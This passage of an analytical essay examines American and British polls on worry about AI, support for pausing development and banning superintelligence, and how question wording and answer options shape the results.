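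### How Rethink Priorities measures worry

Rethink Priorities runs Pulse, a large repeated survey of American adults. The first wave ran from July to September 2024, and the second, with about 5,600 people, ran from February to April 2025. Respondents said how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Rethink Priorities compared their answers with those it had collected in April and June 2023.

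The comparison uses a measure called the probability of superiority. Take one person at random from the 2025 survey and one from 2023, and see which of them reports more worry. The measure is the chance that it is the person from 2025, with a tie normally counting as half:

PS = P(2025 higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A value of 0.5 means no overall change, and 1 would mean that everyone in 2025 was more worried than anyone in 2023. Rethink Priorities uses this measure because the answers are ranked ("not at all", "only a little bit", "a fair amount" and so on) with no fixed distance between the steps, so an average would be somewhat arbitrary.

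The result was 0.59 against April 2023 and 0.57 against June 2023, increases that Rethink Priorities calls "modest but reliable". It was 0.51 against the 2024 wave, with a range of 0.50 to 0.52.

A simplified version shows what 0.59 means in ordinary percentages. In April 2023, 72% worried only a little or not at all, which leaves 28% who worried more than that. In 2025, the figures were 56% and 44%. Suppose there were only these two groups:

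- The person from 2025 is the more worried one in 0.44 × 0.72, or 32%, of pairs.
- The person from 2023 is the more worried one in 0.28 × 0.56, or 16%, of pairs.
- The other 53% or so are ties.

The probability of superiority is 32% plus half of 53%, or about 0.58, very close to the published figure. So a probability only slightly above an even chance corresponds to a 16-point rise in the share of people who worry at least a fair amount, which is a bigger change than any in the table above. By the same arithmetic, 0.51 corresponds to a rise of about 2 points.

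Rethink Priorities misleadingly describes its result as meaning that 57% to 59% of adults would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than in 2023. In the two-group version, the 2025 respondent is more worried than the 2023 respondent in only a third of pairs, and most of the remaining pairs are ties. The measure also compares different people, so it can't show how many individuals became more worried.

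A 16-point rise is far larger than the sampling error for surveys of this size. But the April 2023 respondents came from Prolific, whose users see less risk in AI than other Americans do. If the Pulse waves drew on a broader pool, some of the rise would be due to the change in respondents.

### Did unease dip before it rose?

Gallup's figures fall and then recover, as do YouGov's on AI causing the end of the human race. Gallup also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, though a drop that small could be chance. Jason Jones's daily survey fits this pattern, with support for AI development rising until about April 2025 and then declining. In these sources, unease was lowest in the first half of 2025 or shortly before.

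Pew found no dip, as the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026. Pulse instead found that worry was clearly higher in 2024 than in 2023, and slightly higher again in early 2025, when the other measures were near their lowest.

The polls also have different starting points. In April 2023, YouGov recorded its highest figure for concern about the end of the human race, and Rethink Priorities recorded its lowest for worry. The open letter had just put extinction in the news, which may have inflated YouGov's result. Most people who say they are concerned about extinction probably don't think about it from day to day. Their concern could fade as the news moved on, even as people encountered AI more often at work and online and found more ordinary reasons to worry. Gallup instead asks people to weigh AI's harms against its benefits. Someone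 who has started using AI could worry about it more often and still think its benefits have grown faster than its harms.

The dip appears in some measures, but unease didn't fall in general. The later rise has broader support. It appears in the YouGov, Gallup and Quinnipiac figures, which cover three different questions about harm and include both an opt-in panel and a telephone poll. Pulse doesn't contradict it, because its second wave ended in April 2025, before much of the rise.

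Most of the increase may have come within a few months. YouGov's measure had peaked by June 2025, and the Gallup and Quinnipiac comparisons both span the middle of that year. Opinion has moved little since then. YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Annenberg's measure was flat in 2026. The exception is Jones's survey, in which support for AI development was still falling in May 2026.

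### Why unease is a poor guide to support for a pause

Concern about AI and support for particular responses to it don't always move together. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points, while expectations of AI's impact on the country did not significantly change. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, but the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by only 5, from 69% to 74%.

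Pulse asked about 2,800 people how far they agreed, from −3 to +3, that AI development should speed up to gain its benefits instead of focusing on the risks. The average was −0.3, or slight disagreement. People who worried more about AI supported acceleration less. Yet between 2024 and 2025, worry and support for acceleration both rose very slightly. The changes are tiny, but they illustrate why a link between two opinions at one moment is not enough to predict how one will change when the other does.

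People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to halt it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of respondents thought it was moving too fast, while about half wanted the government to treat promoting technological innovation as a very or extremely important priority. At least about one in eight respondents must have held both views.

A rise in unease might also add only a few points to support for a pause. Suppose that 70% of people who expect more harm than good from AI would support a pause, along with 45% of everyone else. If the first group grew by 11 points, as in Quinnipiac's polls, and nothing else changed, support would rise by 0.11 × 25, or less than 3 points. With typical weighting, a pollster would need about 5,000 respondents in each of two polls to have a reasonable chance of detecting that increase.

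## Do majorities want superintelligence banned?

Majorities in both countries usually support a ban on superintelligence when pollsters propose one. Support in these polls ranges from 60% to 68%, apart from one American result of 49%. But fewer people choose a permanent ban when offered a milder option. In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, 30% of Americans said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34% would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

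Most people therefore oppose building superintelligence now, but the polls don't show a majority for outlawing it forever. Groups that campaign for restrictions paid for most of these polls, so exactly what respondents read is especially important.

### Britain: 60% in 2023 and 60% in 2025

YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. At least 27% of respondents therefore supported the safety law but not the ban.

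ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the level of support for each measure, but not the full questions, the answer options, their order or the share opposed. Without the share opposed, we can't tell whether the ban was very popular, with perhaps 10% against it, or controversial, with 35%.

According to the summary, YouGov asked the same people about prohibiting AI with three different abilities. Support was 75% for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment (the computers where its developers confine it), 63% for AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 60% for AI smarter than humans. The 15-point gap between the first and the last is far too big to be chance, so respondents were more willing to prohibit AI with a plainly dangerous ability than AI that is only smarter than humans.

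Asking about speed made a similar difference. In the same poll, 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, 13 points more than supported the ban. Some Britons evidently object to superintelligence arriving soon but would accept it later.

YouGov had asked about the same subjects on 18 and 19 October 2023. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 74% of respondents wanted public policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. Sixty percent supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, and the same share thought policy should prevent superhuman AI outright instead of just delaying it.

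Support for stopping a rapid arrival went from 74% to 73%, and support for a ban stayed at 60%. These figures suggest that opinion was stable, but the earlier ban question was about a treaty and the later one was about a British law. A British law is open to the objection that Britain would hold itself back while other countries carried on, whereas the treaty would presumably have bound them too. If that made the treaty easier to support, an unchanged 60% could hide a rise in support for a ban. The 2023 question about outright prevention may be a closer match to the later question, but ControlAI's summaries paraphrase both.

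Even if YouGov had repeated a question word for word, two samples of about 2,000 people could differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. The two polls make a large swing in British opinion unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest one.

The AI Policy Institute asked Americans very similar questions. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, lists the results without a date in *Polls and surveys*. Americans supported a treaty banning any "smarter-than-human" AI by 49% to 20%, and preventing AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" by 70% to 14%. As in Britain, preventing a rapid arrival was more popular than a ban, here by 21 points.

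American support for the treaty is 11 points below British support. Two pollsters asking the same question of the same population can differ by nearly that much, so the gap is weak evidence that Britons are keener on a ban. Many Americans also took neither side, and 71% of those who took a side supported the treaty.

### What the Future of Life Institute told its respondents

FLI's survey gave much fuller explanations than a typical poll. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran it, first gave the 2,000 respondents a written definition of "expert-level AI" as systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match skilled professionals at many kinds of work. The examples included running a scientific research project from start to finish, treating patients and managing a company's strategy.

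Superhuman AI, by contrast, would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It might invent new technologies, outmanoeuvre human organisations or design even better AI. Respondents read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within only months or weeks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

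The survey then asked them to rate reasons for and against building it:

| Reason to develop superhuman AI | Good reason | Reason not to develop it | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Concentration of power | 65% |
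| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Space exploration | 56% | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of society and values | 61% |

Respondents therefore saw a serious case for superhuman AI, and most found parts of it persuasive. This makes FLI's result more convincing than one from a question that mentions only the danger. Still, 23% rated human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may believe the benefits justify the risk or that the risk is imaginary, but others probably misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad.

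Only 17% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. Another 40% would wait for proof that expert-level AI was safe and controllable. The different answers for the two kinds of AI suggest that respondents weren't simply rejecting anything called "advanced AI".

FLI's combined total of 64% on superhuman AI is a reasonable measure of support for its own superintelligence statement, which asks for a prohibition that could end. But support for a ban with no end date is closer to 30%.

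Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. This is separate from the survey's other 64% figure and comes from a different question, in which respondents rated several approaches separately and could support as many as they liked.

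"Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support and 12% opposition, and a similar share wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Since 64% supported an immediate pause, and 73% and 64% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and a pause. They may have wanted the pause first and slow development afterwards, but not all of the 64% can have rejected continued development.

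Other combinations are harder to explain. Regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause, so at least 28% of respondents must have supported both. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. If people agree with nearly every policy on a list, we learn little about which one they would choose.

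FLI emphasised that better-informed respondents were more cautious. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI could already do and found that 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI either never built or built only once confirmed safe, compared with 49% of low scorers.

However, the test included questions on whether AI could deceive humans and whether it could act to prevent people from shutting it down. People earned points for believing it could, so the score partly measures belief in the dangers that make people cautious. Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern, with those who called themselves advanced or expert more open to building superhuman AI. More than half of those opposed to building it under current conditions said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding. The survey doesn't show whether learning more about AI makes people favour a ban.

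### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Less than a week later, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it.

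Support for the Sanders/Casar bill was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports these figures but doesn't give the question's wording or indicate that voters read arguments against the bill. It also doesn't say whether the poll told voters that Sanders was behind it. If so, 63% support among Republicans would be remarkable, but otherwise the question left out something Republican voters would soon hear in any real campaign over the bill.

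About 7% of respondents to the Data for Progress poll gave no opinion, compared with 17% to 26% in YouGov's and Verasight's polls about a pause. The pollster may have described the bill at some length, which helps people form a view on the spot. Likely voters also tend to have firmer opinions, and AI was more familiar in 2026 than in 2023.

The poll combined a pause and a permanent ban in one proposal, so it can't show how many people wanted superintelligence banned. Someone who supported only the pause had to accept both or reject both. Verasight had found 67% support for a temporary pause a year earlier, so the pause could account for much of the 68%.

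Respondents may also have pictured something narrower than what the bill covers. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. But Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system could meet that definition without resisting shutdown, and some frontier systems of 2026 arguably already meet it. A separate clause covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

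Data for Progress published its result two weeks before the lawmakers unveiled the legislation on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill would require federal approval before companies could deploy advanced AI, and that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The 68% is good evidence that voters liked the basic idea, but it doesn't show how support would hold up in a debate over the details, where opponents would be sure to mention the prison terms.

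### Why support a ban on something that doesn't exist?

"Smarter than human" can mean several things. It could describe a chess program that outplays every human but can't do anything else, or a chatbot that already knows more than the person being polled. Other people may think of robots from films. Definitions like FLI's reduce this confusion, but they also tell respondents things that most of the public hasn't heard.

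Many people also expect superintelligence soon, so for them a ban is a decision about the near future. In FLI's survey, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. Overall, 67% expected someone to develop it, while 23% thought technical obstacles or government would prevent it. The respondents had just read that companies intended to build it, which may have made it seem closer.

Everyone else would lose nothing today from a ban on superintelligence, since they don't use it or depend on it for work. A ban on existing chatbots, by contrast, would affect many people, since 46% of FLI's respondents used AI tools at least weekly. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible might see no harm in prohibiting it as a precaution.

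This can't be the whole explanation, because FLI's respondents had considered what they might give up. Most thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, yet 64% wanted it never built or delayed until confirmed safe. But a cure that might exist one day is easier to give up than one a doctor is offering. Support could fall quickly if a company announced a system that could cure a common cancer and a ban blocked it, or rise quickly after a serious accident.

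Campaigners also say a ban on superintelligence would still allow other AI. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that the public wanted "systems that help them, not systems that replace them". That may be why a ban on smarter-than-human AI polls well in Britain even though a ban on AI research is unpopular there.

### A stable majority, or agreement with a described danger?

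ControlAI and FLI both say their polls amount to a mandate, and the results support them in some ways. Support for a ban was 60% or more in both of ControlAI's polls and in the poll on the Sanders–Casar bill. In 2023, ControlAI also reported majorities for the treaty among every party's voters, with support from 60% of people who had voted to remain in the European Union and 69% of those who had voted to leave. Support across the whole sample was 60%, so people who hadn't voted in the referendum must have been less supportive.

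A sceptic would say that respondents are reacting to the danger described in the question. Few people have thought much about superintelligence before being polled, and if a pollster tells them it could escape human control and then offers a way to stop it, it is natural to say yes. The British poll supports this view, since prohibiting AI that could escape was 15 points more popular than prohibiting AI that was smarter than humans. FLI's survey also supports it, because some respondents backed policies that are hard to reconcile.

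Other results don't fit the sceptical reading well, though. FLI's respondents read about benefits as well as risks, and they didn't accept everything in the survey. They read that many researchers expected expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI within months or weeks, but few respondents thought it would happen quickly.

Careless respondents who say yes to everything probably don't explain the majorities either. If they had made up 7% of ControlAI's sample, support among everyone else would still have been 57%. People who answer sincerely but are swayed by a question's slant are a bigger worry, and their number is much harder to estimate.

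The sponsors are right that the public opposes building superintelligence under current conditions. In FLI's survey, 64% opposed it, while 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Even a large bias from the wording would be unlikely to reverse that 48-point gap.

The sceptics have a stronger case on what people want done about superintelligence. Miotti himself set a condition, saying that companies should not pursue it "until we know how to prove that they're safe". The lawmakers' statement that accompanied ControlAI's 2025 poll called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which need not mean a ban. When the AI Policy Institute asked American voters in June 2026 to choose between required safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban.

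### Has support for a ban changed?

None of these questions has a second result in confirmed identical wording, so none of them can show a trend.

| Date | Country | Pollster or sponsor | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Britain | YouGov for ControlAI | International treaty banning smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| Undated | US | AI Policy Institute | International treaty banning smarter-than-human AI | 49% |
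| January 2025 | Britain | YouGov for ControlAI | Prohibition of smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| September–October 2025 | US | Bryson Gillette for FLI | Superhuman AI never developed | 30% |
| September–October 2025 | US | Bryson Gillette for FLI | Superhuman AI never developed, or only once confirmed safe | 64% |
| September 2026 | US | Data for Progress | Permanent ban on superintelligence plus a temporary pause on advanced AI | 68% |

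The American figures of 49%, 64% and 68% can't be read as a trend, because each refers to a different policy. The 49% is for a treaty, the 64% includes people who would eventually allow superintelligence, and the 68% is for a policy that also pauses other AI. The apparent rise would almost disappear if the series started with the Sentience Institute's 2023 finding that 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

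The two British polls come closest to repeating a question, as they share a sponsor and a pollster and cover similar subjects. ControlAI could measure a trend by asking YouGov to repeat the 2025 questions in the same order and publishing the full wording. FLI could do the same in the United States. It has encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys of this kind, and a pollster with no position on superintelligence could start by reusing FLI's definitions and answer options.

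## Has British support for slowing AI changed since 2023?

The closest British pollsters have come to repeating a question about slowing AI is Public First's question about banning new AI research. In March 2023, 20% of adults said a ban was a good idea, and in 2024, 17% wanted one straight away. Public First changed the answer options between the two polls, which alone could explain the difference.

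Other British surveys show growing worry about AI and growing support for laws to govern it. They provide much less evidence on whether more people want it slowed, because few included a question about that, and those questions all differed.

### A ban on AI research, asked twice

In the first British edition of Public First's *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) asked 2,000 adults about several policies for slowing or controlling AI. Twenty percent thought a ban on new AI research was a good idea, while 42% wanted the government to spend more on AI research and 62% wanted a new regulator like the one that licenses medicines.

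A year later, Dupont and colleagues asked how urgent people thought each policy was, and let them say that a policy wasn't necessary now but that they were open to it later. This time 17% wanted a research ban now, 40% called it a bad idea, and around half were open to it at some point. That half must include the 17%, because only 43% of respondents chose neither "now" nor "bad idea". So about a third of the sample chose "later", an answer that the 2023 report doesn't mention.

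We can't know how that third would have answered in 2023, so support may have fallen slightly, stayed the same or risen a lot. If one in ten of them would have called the ban a good idea, the 2024 figure on the old basis would be 20%, the same as before. If half would have, it would be about 34%, a large rise. If none would have, support fell by 3 points, about the most that chance would normally produce between two weighted samples of 2,000.

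With the new option, whether the ban looks unpopular also depends on what counts as support. ITIF reported that the ban was the only policy that more British adults opposed than supported, which is true if support means wanting the ban now. But more people were open to a ban at some point than rejected it outright.

It is also unclear exactly what respondents were asked to judge. Dupont and colleagues describe their list of policies as running from clear labelling to "a pause on new research", but the result they report is for a ban. They may have used both words for one item. If the pause was a separate item, more people must have wanted it now than called it a bad idea, since the ban was the only policy for which this wasn't the case. Support for the pause could have been no more than 56%, however, because that was the figure for the last of the ten most supported policies, and the pause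 isn't among them.

Public First repeated several other questions with less disruption:

| Public First, UK adults | March 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing faster than I expected | 38% | 54% | +16 |
| AI will increase unemployment | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| Governments should try to stop AI taking human jobs | 57% | 56% | −1 |
| Human-level AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 47% | −2 |
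| AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 100 years | 21% | 24% | +3 |

With typical weighting, a change of about 4 points in the first four rows, or a little over 3 in the last, would be more than chance usually produces. Only the change in the first row is that large. The wording of the extinction question changed slightly, from "advanced AI" to "a superintelligence".

Britons were far more surprised by the speed of AI in 2024 than in 2023, but their expectations about jobs, human-level AI and extinction had hardly changed. Surprise could lead people to want a slowdown, but it could also just mean that more of them had tried ChatGPT, since the share who had used it more than once rose from 19% to 43%.

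### Slower, but not behind China

Given the potential benefits and risks of advanced AI, 40% of British adults in the 2024 survey wanted to slow its development, 35% wanted to keep to about the present pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

Slowing down was the most popular answer, but well short of a majority. Public First reported this question alongside others on superintelligence, in which 51% said that trying to create it was a bad idea and 60% said it was dangerous. At least 11% of respondents therefore thought creating superintelligence was a bad idea but did not choose to slow advanced AI. Some of them may have taken "advanced AI" to mean something more ordinary, such as a better chatbot, and seen no need to slow it.

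Dupont and colleagues then tested whether caution survived a cost. Respondents had to choose between two positions:

- 39% said that the UK should seek to stay at the technological frontier and develop new systems rapidly, so that it had the world's most powerful ones.
- 43% said that it should develop them responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead.
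- 18% didn't know.

The 4-point lead for responsible development is a statistical tie. With a sample of 2,000 people, the margin of error on such a lead is 4 points before accounting for weighting, which makes it larger.

The 40% and the 43% may not be the same people, though the figures look consistent. The second question offers no option to keep the present pace, so anyone content with it had to pick a side. It also links slowing down to the word "responsibly", which few people would oppose, and to China leading, which few would want. When Public First showed respondents a list of arguments for each side, they agreed with both sets about equally.

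Some respondents also did not feel strongly about their choices. When asked to explain her answer, a 55-year-old woman who had chosen responsible development wrote, "I think the country has more important issues at the moment."

### More people want laws

The best British evidence of change comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. *How do people feel about AI?* asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and let them pick as many answers as they liked. The share who picked laws and regulations rose from 62% in the first survey to 72% in the second, which ran in October and November 2024.

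Modhvadia points out in *How do people feel about AI?*, a set of slides on the two datasets, that both surveys used random samples. NatCen drew the second sample from its probability panel and interviewed 3,513 people, including 222 by telephone, so it reached some people who never go online. A 10-point rise between samples like these is very unlikely to be chance. Even if the first survey had questioned only 1,000 people and both surveys had a design effect of 2, a 5-point rise would have been statistically significant.

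The institute qualifies its headline, calling comparisons between the two surveys "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time", partly because the samples differ. The first survey covered Great Britain, while the second added Northern Ireland and deliberately included extra people with low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds.

Neither difference is likely to matter much. The institute weighted the second sample to match the population, which should correct for the extra recruitment. About 4% of respondents were from Northern Ireland, so even if all of them had chosen laws, they would have raised the total by little more than a point.

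Two features of the questionnaire worry me more. The first survey covered 17 uses of AI and the second only eight, so people had considered different uses before they reached the question about laws. And when respondents can tick several boxes, a figure can rise because people tick more boxes overall. Some of the institute's other large increases also come from questions of this kind, such as the rise from 38% to 56% in the share worried that police facial recognition would gather and share their personal information.

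But concern also rose on questions where people couldn't tick extra boxes. The institute asked about each use of AI separately, and the share concerned about AI deciding welfare eligibility rose from 44% to 59%. Of the six uses covered by both surveys, perceived benefits outweighed concerns for five in the first survey and only three by late 2024. So a good part of the increase in support for laws is probably real.

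It is less clear when the wish for laws grew. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) dates the 62% to 2023 but also explains that the institutes carried out that survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The rise could therefore have happened at any time between then and late 2024. In Pew's American surveys, nearly all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. If British opinion followed the same pattern, the wish for laws could have been flat since that summer.

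The result is also only distantly related to support for slowing AI, because the surveys asked about uses of AI such as cancer scans, driverless cars and loan decisions, not about building new frontier models.

Laws could even help AI spread faster, since people who would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws might use it more once they existed. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that making AI "safe before sale" is imperative for building public confidence and enabling deployment.

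NatCen's chapter on AI attitudes in its *British Social Attitudes* series, published in July 2025, found broad support for regulation. It uses the same late-2024 interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm the 72%.

### The readings from 2025 and 2026

Three later surveys come closer to the subject of speed.

UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* found that 65% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 2% too slowly. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for the research group Diffusion between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The published margin of error is 2.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.1. That is high, but the survey deliberately oversampled Black and Asian adults and voters in marginal seats, then weighted them back down.

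Only 14.7% of the sample remembered voting Conservative in 2024, when 23.7% of voters did. Diffusion attributes the gap to faulty memories, which do distort recalled votes, and didn't weight by past vote. Even if the sample was short of Conservatives, the effect on the headline figure would be small. If Conservatives differed from everyone else by 15 points on whether AI was moving too fast, raising their share of the sample by the missing 9 points would move the overall figure by about 1.4 points.

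The survey also asked people to choose between two views of AI safety. Most (78%) said the government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% said they would trust the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. About 11% weren't sure.

People can support a power to halt risky AI without wanting a pause now. This power already had wide support in late 2024, when 88% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The drop from 88% to 78% in 2025 doesn't mean that support fell, because it is easier to call something important than to prefer it to an alternative.

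UK Compass makes the opposite mistake. It found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and it presents this as the latest point in a trend that "has been climbing consistently for years". The earlier points are 62% and 72% from the Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys, then 89% from a poll of 1,928 adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran in September 2025.

Only the rise from 62% to 72% is evidence of a change, because the figures come from three different questions. The 62% and 72% are from a question about what would make people comfortable. The 89% is the share who thought safety should take priority over speed, even if this meant slowing development. The 85% is from a choice between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines, so the 4-point difference between it and the 89% is not evidence that support fell in the autumn of 2025.

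The Ada Lovelace Institute argues for binding rules, and Diffusion's report advises campaigners on how to win people over to regulation, so the wording of the polls they sponsored deserves close scrutiny. This is particularly true of the question behind the 89% result, since hardly anyone will tell a pollster that speed should come before safety.

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) has the most recent question about slowing AI. Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April 2026 and asked which of two statements was closer to their view. Most (66%) wanted AI companies to be closely regulated to limit accidental harm, even if that slowed development. Only 13% thought companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that risked unintended harm, and 21% didn't know.

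In the same survey, 53% wanted to protect jobs and working conditions even if businesses adopted AI more slowly and economic growth was weaker, while 22% put adoption and growth first. (The university's headline gives 55%, but its chart shows 53%.) The question was about how fast employers adopt AI, which a country could slow without delaying any new models.

| Date | Survey | Cautious answer | Share | Alternative | Share |
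|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Public First | Slow the development of advanced AI | 40% | Accelerate it | 10% |
| 2024 | Public First | Develop AI responsibly, even if slower and China leads | 43% | Stay at the frontier | 39% |
| September 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute | Put safety before speed, even if this slows development | 89% | Not reported | |
| December 2025 | Diffusion/YouGov | Give government powers to halt risky AI | 78% | Trust companies to manage safety | 10% |
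| April 2026 | King's College London/Opinium | Regulate companies closely, even if this slows development | 66% | Let them develop AI as fast as possible | 13% |

The cautious answer's rise from 43% in 2024 to 66% in 2026 is weak evidence of a trend because the two questions offered very different alternatives. Both mentioned slowing down as an acceptable tradeoff, but people who rejected the cautious answer in 2024 were choosing to keep Britain at the frontier, while those who rejected it in 2026 were choosing to let companies risk harm. The alternative's share fell from 39% to 13%, as one would expect with a less attractive alternative even if nobody had changed their mind.

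Most of the cautious answers also measure whether people would tolerate a slowdown more than whether they want one. The 66% includes people who want close regulation, whether they regret that it will slow AI down or hope it will. Public First's three-way question is the only one in the table about whether people want development slowed for its own sake, and it has the lowest figure.

In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics found that 38% of adults in Great Britain thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought it brought more benefits than risks, and 43% thought it brought an equal amount of each. When people are worried about AI but this undecided about its overall value, support for slowing it down could plausibly be 40% on one question and 66% on another.

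ControlAI's polls found 60% support for a ban on superintelligence in both October 2023 and January 2025. They are the other British evidence that opinion on restrictions stayed roughly level for part of this period.

### Are Britons keener than Americans to slow AI?

Public First is the best source for a comparison because it asked about the same ban in both countries in March 2023. The ban was considered a good idea by 24% of Americans and 20% of Britons, a difference just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on funding was much clearer, with 42% of Britons and 31% of Americans in favour of more government money for AI research.

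The gap was similar in 2024, when 22% of Americans called the ban a good idea and 17% of Britons wanted it now. The Center for Data Innovation published the American figure, but it is probably from Public First too, since Dupont and colleagues say the firm ran four polls across the two countries that year.

If so, the figure fell by 2 points in the United States and 3 in Britain between the two years. A change in the answer options should affect both countries in much the same way, so whatever happened to opinion on a research ban, there is no sign that Britain moved differently from the United States.

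These results suggest that Britons are slightly less inclined than Americans to stop AI research. They don't show which country would be keener to slow frontier AI, because "new research into AI" includes university work on cancer scans, and Britons may think better of publicly funded science than Americans do. Support for a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI was higher in Britain than in the US, though the British and American polls had different sponsors.

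Diffusion's 65% for "too fast" may not be directly comparable with the identical figure in The Economist/YouGov's American poll of late May 2026. YouGov collected the answers to both, but the polls were six months apart and had different clients, so the wording may well differ too.

King's College London compares several of its British results with American answers to the same statements, but Opinium collected the British answers and Ipsos the American ones. Only 28% of Britons agreed that AI will create enough new jobs to replace those lost, compared with 35% of Americans, but part of that gap arises because 24% of Britons said they didn't know, twice the American share. Among people who gave an opinion, 37% of Britons and 40% of Americans agreed, so the gap shrinks from 7 points to 3. Britons may be less sure of their views, or Opinium may have made "don't know" easier to choose.

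### A much thinner record

Between April 2023 and August 2025, at least seven American polls asked about a pause, and in 2026 alone four asked whether AI was moving too fast. The British surveys covered here include one question that may have been about either a pause or a ban, and one on whether AI is moving too fast. Other British polls on these subjects may exist, but the difference in number is still large.

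The Ada Lovelace, Turing and ONS surveys of British attitudes to AI mostly cover benefits, risks, trust and regulation, and leave out the speed of development. The first two are as carefully sampled as most American surveys, and the ONS regularly questions large numbers of people.

With so few polls, a misleading one is hard to spot. When YouGov found 69% support for a pause in America in April 2023, other polls that month soon showed that the figure was on the high side. There is no second poll to check Public First's 40% or Diffusion's 65% against, so either could be 8 points too high or too low without anyone being able to tell.

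Britain could soon have a proper series on whether people would accept slower AI development, if Opinium repeats the question about regulating AI companies in the same words. King's College London describes its April 2026 survey as the first findings from a new tracker. With 2,000 respondents each time and typical weighting, a change of about 4 points from the 66% would be larger than chance usually produces. Public First could also repeat its question offering a choice between accelerating, keeping pace and slowing down, which would show how far British opinion has moved since 2024.

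## How much does support depend on how the question is put?

In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters two questions about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, describing the ban in almost identical words each time. The share who chose the ban was 63% when the only alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was required safety standards.

American support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which other options the poll offers. Support for developing AI carefully, under rules, varies much less. It is usually between 60% and 90%, and falls to about half mainly when the question mentions China.

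### How wording changes answers

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence bias. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, it is more common among less educated and less informed people, and a choice between two alternatives is a better format. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of the June survey, include three statements of the riskier kind:

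- 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".
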